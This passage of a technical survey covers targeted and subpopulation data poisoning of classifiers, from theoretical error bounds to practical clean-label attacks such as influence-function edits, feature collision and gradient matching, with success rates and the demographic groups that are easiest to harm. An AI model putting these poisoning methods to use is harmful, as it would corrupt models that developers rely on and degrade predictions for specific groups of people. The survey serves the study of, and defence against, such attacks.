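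Suppose the learner's average error on such problems is ε. The attacker places the arc at random around x, so x is a typical point of the arc. The learner then fails to give x the swapped label with probability at most ε/(η/3) = 3ε/η. At η = 0.1%, a learner with a clean error of 0.003% is wrong on at least 91% of inputs when the attacker knows the input. The count for untargeted attacks still limits the average error from any single poisoned set to about 0.2%.

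The voting learner avoids this because it is less accurate on clean data. About nine in ten of its groups of 143 examples contain nothing from either arc, so most of its classifiers are trained without any swapped labels. Those classifiers would also miss an equally rare real pattern. Gao and colleagues conclude that any learner that resists these attacks must have an error of order η that more data won't remove.

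Their experiments on real datasets fit this pattern. They compared nearest-neighbour classification, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and found that the more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to attack at a single input. Dropout and a penalty on the squared size of the weights, two common forms of regularisation, didn't help. They suggest that models which fit their training data closely are easier to mislead at one point. This explanation agrees with the construction, though a comparison of only four kinds of model is weak evidence for a general rule.

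### When no classifier is perfect

Real labels are often noisy, so no classifier in the class is always right. The simplest case has one input, whose label is 1 with probability p. A learner who knew p would have an error of min(p, 1 − p). The actual learner must guess the next label from n earlier ones, after an attacker who knows that next label has changed up to ηn of them.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner can fail badly here. One example is a learner that predicts the majority label among a million labels, each of which is one with probability p = 1/2. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 500, so it is nearly always within 2,000 of half a million. An attacker who can change slightly more than 2,000 labels, about 0.2%, can make either label the majority, so the learner is wrong almost every time instead of half the time.

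Every other deterministic rule also has a tipping point, a value of p at which it answers 1 with probability 1/2. The probability of answering 1 is a polynomial in p, and it must be 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, because otherwise the rule is always wrong at one of these ends. An inequality of Michel Talagrand implies that at the tipping point, the attacker can get either answer from almost any sample by changing about √(n ln(2n)) labels, which is about 3,800 labels out of a million. So no deterministic learner can guarantee an error below twice the best possible. But Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best possible error, plus a term of order dη.

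Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomised learners do better. For the single input, the learner can draw about 1/η labels at random and take their majority. At η = 1% it draws 100 labels, of which the attacker has altered one on average. One altered label changes the majority only if the count is almost tied, which happens with probability about 8% when p = 1/2. The small sample also causes some mistakes when p is close to 1/2. Both effects add error of order √η.

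No learner can do better than order √η. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner answers 1 when it trains on clean labels. If the learner's excess error without an attack is above √η, the bound holds. Otherwise F is at most 1/4 at p = 1/2 − 2√η and at least 3/4 at p = 1/2 + 2√η, so it rises by at least 1/2 between these two values of p. The interval between them contains 2/√η windows of width 2η, so F rises by at least √η/4 in at least one window.

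Let p* be the centre of that window. The attacker can alter about ηn labels at random to make a sample with p = p* look like a clean one with p = p* + η or p = p* − η. The attacker raises the apparent p when the correct answer is 0 and lowers it when the answer is 1. The excess error is then at least √η/8, which is half the rise of F across the window. At η = 1%, that is 1.25 percentage points.

If d inputs are equally common, each makes up a share 1/d of the data. An attacker who uses the whole budget η on one input controls a share dη of its examples, which suggests an excess error of order √(dη). This argument is incomplete because the attacker must fix the label probabilities of all d inputs in advance, and the learner might infer one from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues complete it by drawing each probability independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

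For general classes, their learner picks a classifier at random and favours those with fewer mistakes. If there are m classifiers, it chooses h with probability proportional to

exp(−λ × error of h on the training set), with λ = √(ln m / η).

Changing a share η of the data changes each classifier's training error by at most η, so the probability of choosing any given classifier changes by a factor of at most e^(2λη), which is close to 1 when η ln m is small. This technique comes from differential privacy, where it limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. For infinite classes, the learner first picks a finite set of representative classifiers using a random subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples, which is small enough that it probably contains no poison.

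This learner's excess error is at most 36√(ηd) ln(e/(ηd)), and the lower bound for all learners is √(ηd)/36. The upper bound is below 1 only when ηd is less than about four in a million, so for now it establishes the rate but gives no useful guarantee at realistic values of ηd. More data doesn't change the rate, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(ηd) at infinitely many sample sizes.

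The rates compare as follows at η = 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms in the two targeted columns.

| VC dimension d | Untargeted error, 2η | Targeted error when a perfect classifier exists, dη | Targeted excess error otherwise, √(dη) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 10% | 32% |

Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomised learner can keep its advantage even if the attacker can see its random numbers and so faces a deterministic rule. Their learner draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if r is at most q, where q is the probability that the original randomised learner would answer 1. If the correct label is 0, the attacker's best poisoned set is the one that makes q as large as possible, whatever r is, so knowing r doesn't help the attacker. The randomness still helps the learner because r sets the value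 of q at which the answer changes, and the data distribution cannot depend on r.

### Poison with correct labels

All the attacks above use false labels, which a careful curator might notice. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples but cannot change or remove existing ones. They assume that the class contains a perfect classifier.

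These additions can't raise the average error much. A classifier that fits the enlarged training set also fits the original clean sample, so the usual bound, about d/n up to logarithmic factors, still applies even if the attacker supplies nearly all the data.

A single input can still be completely unprotected. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label is always negative, and the learner may label one interval positive. One learner that fits the data perfectly chooses the longest interval containing no negative example. With 1,000 examples spread evenly at random, the gaps between neighbours average about 0.001 in length. To make the learner wrong about an input x, the attacker adds negative examples to all the longer gaps until the gap around x is the longest. If that gap is of average length, this takes about 580 examples. The final classifier is wrong on only about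 0.1% of inputs, but the attacker can make any x outside the training set one of them. A learner that chooses the shortest interval consistent with the data doesn't have this weakness, because adding correctly labelled examples never makes it wrong about an input it had right.

If inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of a linear classifier in two or more dimensions, no learner is safe from an attacker who can add any number of correctly labeled examples. If there is a gap around the boundary that contains no inputs, a learner can be safe, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. The support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, needs exponentially many even when the gap is large and the attacker adds only one example.

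When the attacker can add at most t examples, Blum and colleagues find that about dt/ε clean examples are enough to keep the share of attackable inputs below ε, and that some classes need that many. With n clean examples, ε is therefore about dt/n, which is about dη when η is small because t/n is then close to η. The rate with false labels is also of order dη, so banning them doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

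### Amplifying a small chance of failure

Even with clean data, a learner has some probability μ of getting a given input x wrong, depending on which training examples it receives. Another line of work studies how far an attacker can raise μ using correctly labelled examples.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, let the attacker replace each example with probability η, without choosing which ones. Their attack works against any learner, runs in polynomial time, and raises the failure probability by at least

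η/(1 + ημ − η) × μ(1 − μ).

With η = 10%, this raises a failure probability of 50% to about 52.6% and one of 10% to about 11%. The increase is modest, and there is none where μ is zero. These attacks also provably can't stop a learner from achieving a small average error when a perfect classifier exists.

An attacker who can choose which examples to replace is far more powerful. Blum and colleagues summarise later work by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and others, in which such an attacker raises any non-negligible failure probability to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of √n examples, up to logarithmic factors. The replacements again have correct labels.

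The concentration effect that makes deterministic learners fail in the one-input problem also explains this result. Fix x, and call a training set bad if the learner gets x wrong after training on it. For each clean sample, count the fewest replacements that would make it bad. Changing one example changes this count by at most one, so by McDiarmid's inequality the count is within order √n of its average for almost all samples. The count is zero when the clean sample is already bad, which happens with probability μ, so its average can't exceed √(n ln(1/μ)/2). With a million examples and μ = 1%, about 3,000 well-chosen replacements, or 0.3% of the data, are enough to make the learner get x wrong for 99% of clean samples. If μ is one in a million, about 4,100 are enough.

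A learner can resist such an attacker at x only if μ is below roughly exp(−2η²n), which is about 10⁻⁸⁷ for a million examples and η = 1%. Voting learners can make μ this small at many inputs, because a large share of independently trained classifiers would have to fail together. The concentration argument treats one input at a time, so it doesn't show how many inputs have a larger μ.

### Worst cases and ordinary distributions

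A lower bound of order dη means that some distribution is this hard to protect, but a particular dataset may be easier. In the 51-input example, the rare inputs are vulnerable because each appears only 50 times. If each made up 0.25% of the distribution instead of 0.05%, it would appear about 250 times. The attacker would then need 126 changes to reverse a majority but could make only 100, so the targeted error would fall from 2.5% to almost zero, although d would still be 51. The hard distribution also assumes that the label of one input gives no information about the others, but in most real data similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

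Gao and colleagues analyse a more regular case, linear classifiers through the origin with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The VC dimension of this class is also d. To make the learner misclassify x, the attacker must tilt the learned boundary by at least the angle a between x and the true boundary. Two boundaries at angle a classify a share a/π of inputs differently, and the tilted one fits the data as well as the true one once the attacker has relabelled half of those inputs. The attacker therefore needs to relabel a share a/(2π) of the training set.

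In high dimensions, most of the sphere lies close to any given boundary, and a typical point's angle to it is about 1/√d. Gao and colleagues prove that the share of attackable inputs is at most about 5η√d, plus a sampling term. They also prove that a budget of order 1/√d is enough to attack nearly every input if the learner outputs a linear classifier and its clean error goes to zero. The factor of √d is the same as in the regression example and much smaller than the worst-case factor of d.

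At d = 10,000 and η = 0.01%, at most about 5% of inputs are attackable, which is 250 times the untargeted limit of 0.02%. At η = 0.1%, the maximum share is about 47%. The general guarantee of 42ηd is useless at both values of η, because it is below 1 only when η is under 0.00024%.

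## How do attackers change the prediction for one chosen input?

To make a neural network misclassify one photograph, an attacker must choose which training images to change and how. Attackers can't work this out by hand, as they could in the proofs so far, so they treat it as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately.

### Training inside an optimisation problem

Let x be the target, y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants for it, and ℓ(x, y; w) the loss of a model with parameters w on input x with label y. The attacker looks for the poisoned examples B that

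minimise ℓ(x, y′; w*(B)), where w*(B) minimises the average loss on the training set containing B.

The lower level of this problem is the developer's ordinary training run, and the upper level is the attacker's choice of B. The poison B affects the attacker's objective only through the trained parameters, so evaluating one candidate B exactly takes a full training run.

An attacker who controls labels can simply insert x itself with the label y′. A large network can fit almost any training example, so it learns this one too. Most research rules this out with a *clean-label* restriction. The attacker may change the pixels of some training images slightly, often by at most 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, but each image must keep the label a person would give it.

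To solve the problem directly, the attacker must differentiate through every step of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this, but to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than to change one prediction. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, differentiated through only a few training steps at a time. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) report in *Witches' Brew* that one MetaPoison attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, still takes 8,893 passes through the training data. The best-known attacks replace the lower-level problem, training the model, with one that takes less computation.

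### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced retraining with a derivative. Hampel's influence function gives the rate at which an estimate moves when a data point gains a little weight. For the parameters w of a model that minimises a smooth convex loss, the rate for a training example z is

−H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. By the chain rule, the loss at the target x then changes at the rate

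−∇ℓ(x; w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w).

H⁻¹ is large in directions where the other training examples hardly vary. Moving the parameters in such a direction raises the training loss only slightly, so one example can move them a long way. In the regression attack described earlier, the attacker aimed the parameter error along x. For a general model, the attacker can use this formula to find the training examples that push the parameters in a direction that changes the loss at x. Differentiating the formula with respect to the pixels of z then gives the change to that image that raises the loss at x fastest.

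Koh and Liang tested the attack on a large pre-trained image classifier, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 photographs. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of these 591 separately and could flip 57% of the predictions by altering one training image, 77% by altering two, and all but one by altering ten (0.56% of the data). The alterations were invisible, but in the features that the last layer receives, the altered images moved about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its class.

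Koh and Liang didn't report the model's overall accuracy after the attack, so their experiment doesn't establish how much the attack changed other predictions. However, one altered training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog, a case between a targeted and a subpopulation attack. They expected the attack to be harder with more training data, and their training set was small.

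Rosser, Kirk and colleagues returned to the idea in *Infusion* (2026), using approximations that work for larger models. They found that editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data could compete with inserting explicit poison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the effects were reliable only for images, and that they faded with longer training in transformers and language models.

### Feature collision

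Developers often reuse a network that someone else has trained and fit only a new last layer to their own data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this case. Write f(x) for the features that the fixed part of the network computes from x. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from the class y′ and looks for the image p that minimises

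‖f(p) − f(x)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term moves the features of p close to those of the target x. The second term keeps p looking like b, so a person labels it y′. When the new last layer learns to classify p as y′, it usually classifies x as y′ too. The attacker needs to know f but doesn't need to know any of the developer's training data.

On the dog and fish task, Shafahi and colleagues added one such image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated the attack for 1,099 different test images. It succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at most. The last layer has more weights per class (2,048) than there are training examples, so it can always fit the poison. The boundary between the classes turned by 23 degrees on average. The parameters and the prediction at x both changed a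 lot, but very few other test images lay between the old and new boundaries.

If all the layers are trained, a single poisoned image no longer works, because the early layers adjust until the features of p are back among those of its own class, while the features of x stay where they were. To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. On a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pre-trained weights, this succeeded about 60% of the time when the attacker wanted a bird classified as a dog. They give no accuracy figures for these runs.

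Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared many attacks in a common setting in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that these results depend heavily on test conditions. In their benchmark for networks that start from random weights, feature collision succeeded in 0% to 3% of attempts. Without a fixed feature extractor f, the attacker cannot know where the target's features will be.

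### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues approached the problem through the training steps themselves. A network learns by repeatedly moving its parameters against the gradient of the loss on its training examples. If the training set contained x with the label y′, some of these steps would teach the network the wrong answer. The attacker can't insert that example, but can alter other images so that their combined gradient points the same way. The attack therefore minimises

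1 − cos(∇ℓ(x, y′; w), Σ ∇ℓ(p, y; w)),

where the sum runs over the poisoned images p with their correct labels y, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction.

Geiping and colleagues prove that every training step also lowers the attacker's loss if the gradient of the whole training set keeps a positive cosine with the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough. But the attack only optimises the cosine at the parameters of one clean network, so whether the alignment carries over to a network that starts from other random weights has to be tested. In their training runs of an 18-layer network, the average cosine stayed positive throughout with the poison, whereas on clean data it was negative after an early phase.

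In the main experiment, the researchers altered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They then trained eight new networks for each of ten randomly chosen targets, and 90% of the networks gave their target the wanted label. Accuracy on other test images fell from about 92.2% to 92.1%, a change close to the measurement error. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the method succeeded for 80% of targets with changes of at most 8 per pixel value to 0.05% of the images.

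These figures apply when the attacker knows the kind of network being trained. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8, the success rate was 45% on the kind of network the attacker had used and 8% on a very different one. When Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models of undisclosed design, one of five models gave the target the label the attacker wanted.

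An attacker who wants several unrelated errors has to divide the budget among them. At η = 1%, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% for each of two and 36% for each of four. With 16 targets and η = 4%, it was 18% per target, or about three wrong answers per poisoned set. Three errors would add 0.03 percentage points to the error rate on 10,000 test images, while the 2η bound would allow 8 points. So in a real network, average error can stay almost unchanged even when an attacker succeeds against a single chosen target 90% of the time.

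Feature collision and gradient matching are still common test cases for defences, for example in Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*.

### The spread behind an average success rate

Ten targets are too few to tell whether a 90% success rate means that the attack works 90% of the time on every image or every time on 90% of images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, using gradient matching at η = 1%. They attacked each of the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 900 attacks in total. For each attack, they trained eight networks and recorded the share that predicted the attacker's chosen label.

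The mean success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the attacks, all eight networks gave the wanted label, and in 17.44%, fewer than 40% of the networks did. Chance cannot explain this spread, because if every attack had the same 79% probability of working on each network, about 15% would succeed on all eight and only about 1% would succeed on fewer than 40%. Among the attacks that failed on at least one network, the mean success rate was about 49%.

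The average success rate is therefore a poor guide for most people who might use it. An attacker who can choose among targets will do much better than 79%, and one who needs a particular image misclassified may do much worse. The average can be just as misleading about defences. If a defence blocked every attack that had sometimes failed but none that had always worked, the mean would fall from 79% to 59%, but the most exposed targets would be no safer. If a defence cut the mean to 5%, every target might still face a 5% risk, or 5% of targets might be completely unprotected and the rest safe.

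Xu and colleagues recommend that people who evaluate attacks report success on the hardest targets, and that defenders first protect the targets that are easiest to attack. Both groups need to rank targets without running thousands of attacks, so the paper proposes several measures that use only clean models.

*Ergodic prediction accuracy*, or EPA, is the share of the time that a model is right about x during clean training:

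EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{ fₘ,ₙ(x) = y },

where fₘ,ₙ is the model from training run m after n passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes. An image that the model gets right early and keeps right has an EPA near 1. Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, training 72,000 networks in all. For planes, the success rate was 47% in the high group and 94% in the low group.

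| Setting | η | Success, high EPA | Success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, planes | 1% | 47% | 94% |
| Gradient matching, dogs | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| Gradient matching, dogs | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| Feature collision, last layer only | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet | 0.05% | 66% | 25% |

Some of the gap for planes may not come from poisoning. Clean models often misclassify images with a very low EPA, and if a clean model already gives an image the attacker's label, the attack succeeds without doing any damage. But the gap remains in tests that avoid this problem. In the feature-collision test, Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In another test, they compared two groups of planes, both with final confidence in the correct label above 98%, and attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one group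 and 91% in the other. Final confidence was slightly higher in the 91% group, so ranking the groups by it would have put them in the wrong order.

EPA is much weaker at ranking ordinary images than at separating extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, an attack related to feature collision, the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 images each, EPA reversed the order of the groups for one of the wrong labels in the table and gave no consistent order elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned too little for their training histories to be informative.

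EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants, and this matters a great deal. For ships, the hardest wrong label had a mean success rate of 67% and the easiest 93%. Two further measures take the label into account. The *poisoning distance* δ is the smallest step, along the gradient that would teach x the wrong label, after which a clean model gives that label:

δ = min { s > 0 : the model with parameters w − s∇ℓ(x, y′; w) labels x as y′ }.

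It needs only the weights of a trained model. The *budget lower bound* τ starts from the altered parameters w′ that this step produces. For training to settle at w′, the pull of the poisoned examples must cancel that of the clean ones, and each poisoned example can pull only so hard. According to a theorem that Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu proved for linear classifiers, and that Xu and colleagues extend to networks, this requires

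η ≥ τ = max { ⟨w′, g⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0 }.

Here g is the average gradient of the clean examples at w′, c is the number of classes, and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of u ↦ ueᵘ. With ten classes the denominator is about 1.1.

Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest wrong labels for each of the ten classes. Each measure ranked them correctly for eight classes, although the differences were usually smaller than the variation between images. Within groups of images with similar EPA, δ and τ separated easy from hard attacks better than EPA did. Despite its name, τ isn't a safe minimum for the attacker's budget, because it applies to one particular set of altered parameters. The attacker may find others that also give x the wrong label and need less poison.

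A high EPA does not guarantee safety either. For ten images with high EPA, raising η from 1% to 5% raised the success rate of gradient matching only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on ten images with low EPA succeeded 70% of the time at η = 0.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is mostly a property of the target. But the clean-label restriction and the approximate method also limit these attacks. An attacker who could insert 2,500 mislabelled copies of any of the ten high-EPA images could easily change the prediction for that image.

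### Which inputs are easy to attack

Shafahi and colleagues had already found that unusual images are easier targets. Their attack on networks with all layers trained succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen planes, and for 70% of the 50 planes that the clean model classified correctly with the least confidence. They give two reasons. First, an outlier has few training examples around it, so the boundary can move there without causing many other errors. Second, the boundary needs to move only a little to change the prediction for an input close to it. The first reason also explains why sparse regions were vulnerable in kernel regression, and the second underlies the angle a in Gao and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers.

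*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general rule. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get x right, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. The voting learners described earlier suggest why. The training set can be split into only about N/n groups large enough to learn from, and spoiling about half of them is enough to change the prediction. Up to constants, an image that takes 500 examples to learn could withstand about 100 poisoned ones among 50,000, and one that takes 5,000 could withstand about 10. The rule is a conjecture, but it fits the results on EPA, since images that need more data to learn should also be classified correctly less often during training.

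Studies that remove or relabel clean training examples also find that some predictions are easier to change than others. *Datamodels* (2022) estimates the smallest number of training images whose removal would make a model misclassify each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images. For over 25% of the test images, the estimate is fewer than 100, or 0.2% of the training set. Retraining without the selected images confirmed that the estimated number was enough for over 90% of the 300. An attacker who can replace training examples could get the same effect by swapping the selected images for harmless ones.

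Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, propose judging how far to trust a single prediction by the number of training points that would have to be removed to flip it. In text classifiers, they found that this number correlates with the model's predicted probability but provides additional information. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) instead counts the training labels that would have to be changed. Changing less than 2% of the labels flipped the prediction for many test texts, including some about which the model had been confident.

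## How do attackers degrade one subpopulation, and which groups are most exposed?

A subpopulation attack has to work on inputs that may not exist yet, such as next year's loan applications from one kind of household, so the poison must change how the model treats the whole group. Jagielski and colleagues found that adding mislabelled examples from the group to the training data often achieves this.

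### Choosing a group and poisoning it

Their attacker can add examples to the training set but can't see or change the clean ones. The attacker also has an *auxiliary set* of other data from the same distribution, and enough computing power to train a similar model on it. The researchers split each dataset into three non-overlapping parts. They train the developer's model on one, give the attacker another, and use the third only to measure damage. The attacker has never seen the test inputs, so a rise in error on them means the poison has affected the group as a whole.

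If the data come with annotations such as age or race, the attacker can target everyone who shares a given combination of values. Otherwise the attacker trains a network on the auxiliary set and groups the inputs, usually into 100 clusters, by the features that one of the network's layers computes. A new input belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit clusters lost 32.7 points of accuracy on average when the clusters were based on the last layer's features, and 18.7 points when they were based on raw pixels.

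The attacker makes the poison by giving the same wrong label to members of the chosen group from the auxiliary set. The ratio r is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean group members in the training set. This method doesn't directly limit collateral damage, which stays low only if the model can tell the group apart from similar inputs, so the choice of group matters a great deal.

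### Results on images, text and census records

The strongest results came from VGG-16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in all layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. At r = 1, the worst-hit cluster lost 73.8 points of accuracy. Doubling the poison raised this loss only to 74.2 points, and with half the poison the worst-hit cluster still lost 42.6 points.

The paper gives two sizes for this attack. The introduction mentions 126 poisoned images without explaining the number, and the results list a cluster size of 144, averaged over the three values of r. Either way, the attacker controlled between 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set.

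The table shows the accuracy loss, in percentage points, for clusters at r = 1. The face model predicts gender, the text model predicts whether a film review is positive, and the census model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data and model | Worst cluster | Mean of five worst | Mean collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
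| Film reviews, BERT | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Census records, small network | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

The five worst CIFAR-10 clusters averaged 181 images, or 0.7% of the data. By the weighting formula given earlier, errors in one such cluster add about 0.4 points to the average error, and collateral damage adds about three times as much. Some of the collateral damage may be ordinary variation between training runs, since it was −0.3 points for a smaller text model.

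These are the worst of about 100 clusters, ranked by the damage the attack caused, so an attacker who had to choose one cluster in advance should expect to do less damage. The ranking also favours clusters where chance added to the damage. The worst-hit face cluster had 29 training images and probably about 25 test images, so a loss of 50 points amounts to about a dozen faces.

Groups defined by annotations were harder to attack than clusters, but the results show which people an attack could harm. In the census data, poison at r = 2 cut accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face data, the easiest group to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The face network received only pixels as input, so it must have learned features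 that track age and race without any labels for them.

Jagielski and colleagues used Koh and Liang's influence functions to adjust the poisoned faces. When they trained only the network's last layer, this raised the average damage over ten groups from 8.4 to 38.6 points, and each attack took about 5.4 hours. The method was too slow when they trained every layer, and in that case a faster approximation did less damage than plain mislabelling.

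An attacker who doesn't know the developer's network can still do harm, though less. When the clusters came from a different kind of network, the ten worst-hit clusters lost about 16 points on average. The loss was almost the same at r = 0.5 and r = 2, so the poison may not have caused all of it.

Clusters also make targeted attacks easier, because images that a network represents similarly can share much of the poison. In the earlier gradient-matching experiments, an attacker with several unrelated targets had to divide the budget among them. Jagielski and colleagues ran the same attack against sets of 30 test images, with η = 1%. It changed 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were random images of one class.

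### Learners that decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't resist these attacks. Suppose the data consist of k non-overlapping groups, and the learner has access to each input's group. The learner is *locally dependent* if the label it gives to a group depends only on the training labels from that group. It gives each group its majority label, like the learner in the earlier example of small groups.

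1. Among n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k.
2. The attacker adds a copy of every example in that group with the label reversed.
3. The group now has equally many examples of each label, whichever label was correct. The learner would see the same data if all the original labels had been the opposite, so it has no reason to prefer the right answer.

A learner could still be right if it happened to break ties in favour of the original label. One more mislabelled example prevents this, so n/k + 1 poisoned examples are always enough. With 100 groups, this is about 1% of the data.

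When the groups differ in size, the attacker usually needs far fewer poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up a share p of the distribution, a standard concentration bound gives a probability of at most exp(−pn/3) that it has more than 2pn training examples. The paper prints pn/2 in the exponent, which slightly overstates the attacker's chance of success. With n = 1,000, five groups and p = 1%, the count based on k is 200 poisoned examples, but by this bound about 20 are enough at least 96% of the time.

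*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to groups of any size, with a cost that grows in proportion to the group's size.

Jagielski and colleagues note two limits of their theorem. First, a real learner may not treat each group separately, and in the paper's experiments some groups were hard to attack and none fell to zero accuracy, even at r = 2. Second, the theorem covers only defences that run without human input. A carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack, but someone would have to know which groups to check.

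### Why accurate models learn rare groups from single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model that never relies on a handful of examples, as a defender might want, would be less accurate on the kind of data people actually collect. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in many settings. A large share of the photographs belong to combinations that are individually rare, and some of these combinations will appear only once in a training set.

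A learner that sees only one example from a group can't tell how common the group is. If the group's frequency is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, learning its label from that example lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. The learner therefore has to fit both kinds of example to benefit from those in the more common groups.

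Feldman turns this into a lower bound. Let a be the frequency of a group, drawn at random from a known list of frequencies. For any learner,

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × E[number of once-seen groups that the learner gets wrong],

τ₁ = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹].

A group with frequency a appears exactly once among n examples with probability na(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once. Getting one of them wrong adds an average of τ₁ to the error on new inputs.

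If 50,000 examples come from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common group's frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 points higher.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. A mislabelled example does little harm in a common group, where the other examples reveal the correct label, but in a rare group there is nothing to contradict it. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. If a learner chooses each group's label separately, one poisoned example is enough to set the label of a group missing from the clean data, and two can reverse the label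 of a group that appears once.

The argument works only if the learner's prediction on one member of a group carries over to the others, a property Feldman calls *coupling*. He shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the groups are different enough from one another, and expects it to hold for neural networks too. Local dependence is the extreme case, in which every member of a group always gets the same label.

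Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For about 32% of the training images, networks that had trained on the image were at least 30 percentage points more likely to predict its label than networks that hadn't. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points.

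They also found 1,298 test images, or 2.6% of the test set, for which exactly one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 points or more. These images are a natural place to look for vulnerable inputs, although the study did not test poisoning. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings match typical datasets.

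### Why some groups resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that the amount of poison an attack needs depends on much more than the group's size, which would be the only factor if every learner were locally dependent. They studied linear support vector machines and, for each group, looked for the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean data, that made the classifier misclassify at least half of the group.

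Their attack starts from a target model that already makes these errors and adds examples that pull the trained classifier towards it. The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the target model. For one group, the attack needed 87 with a target that fitted the clean data well and 647 with one that fitted it badly.

One study generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets with varying amounts of class overlap and label noise, and split each into 16 clusters. Where the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every cluster could be attacked with little poison. In one such dataset, the hardest to attack of the clusters it highlighted required poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the amount required ranged from just over 5% to almost 36%.

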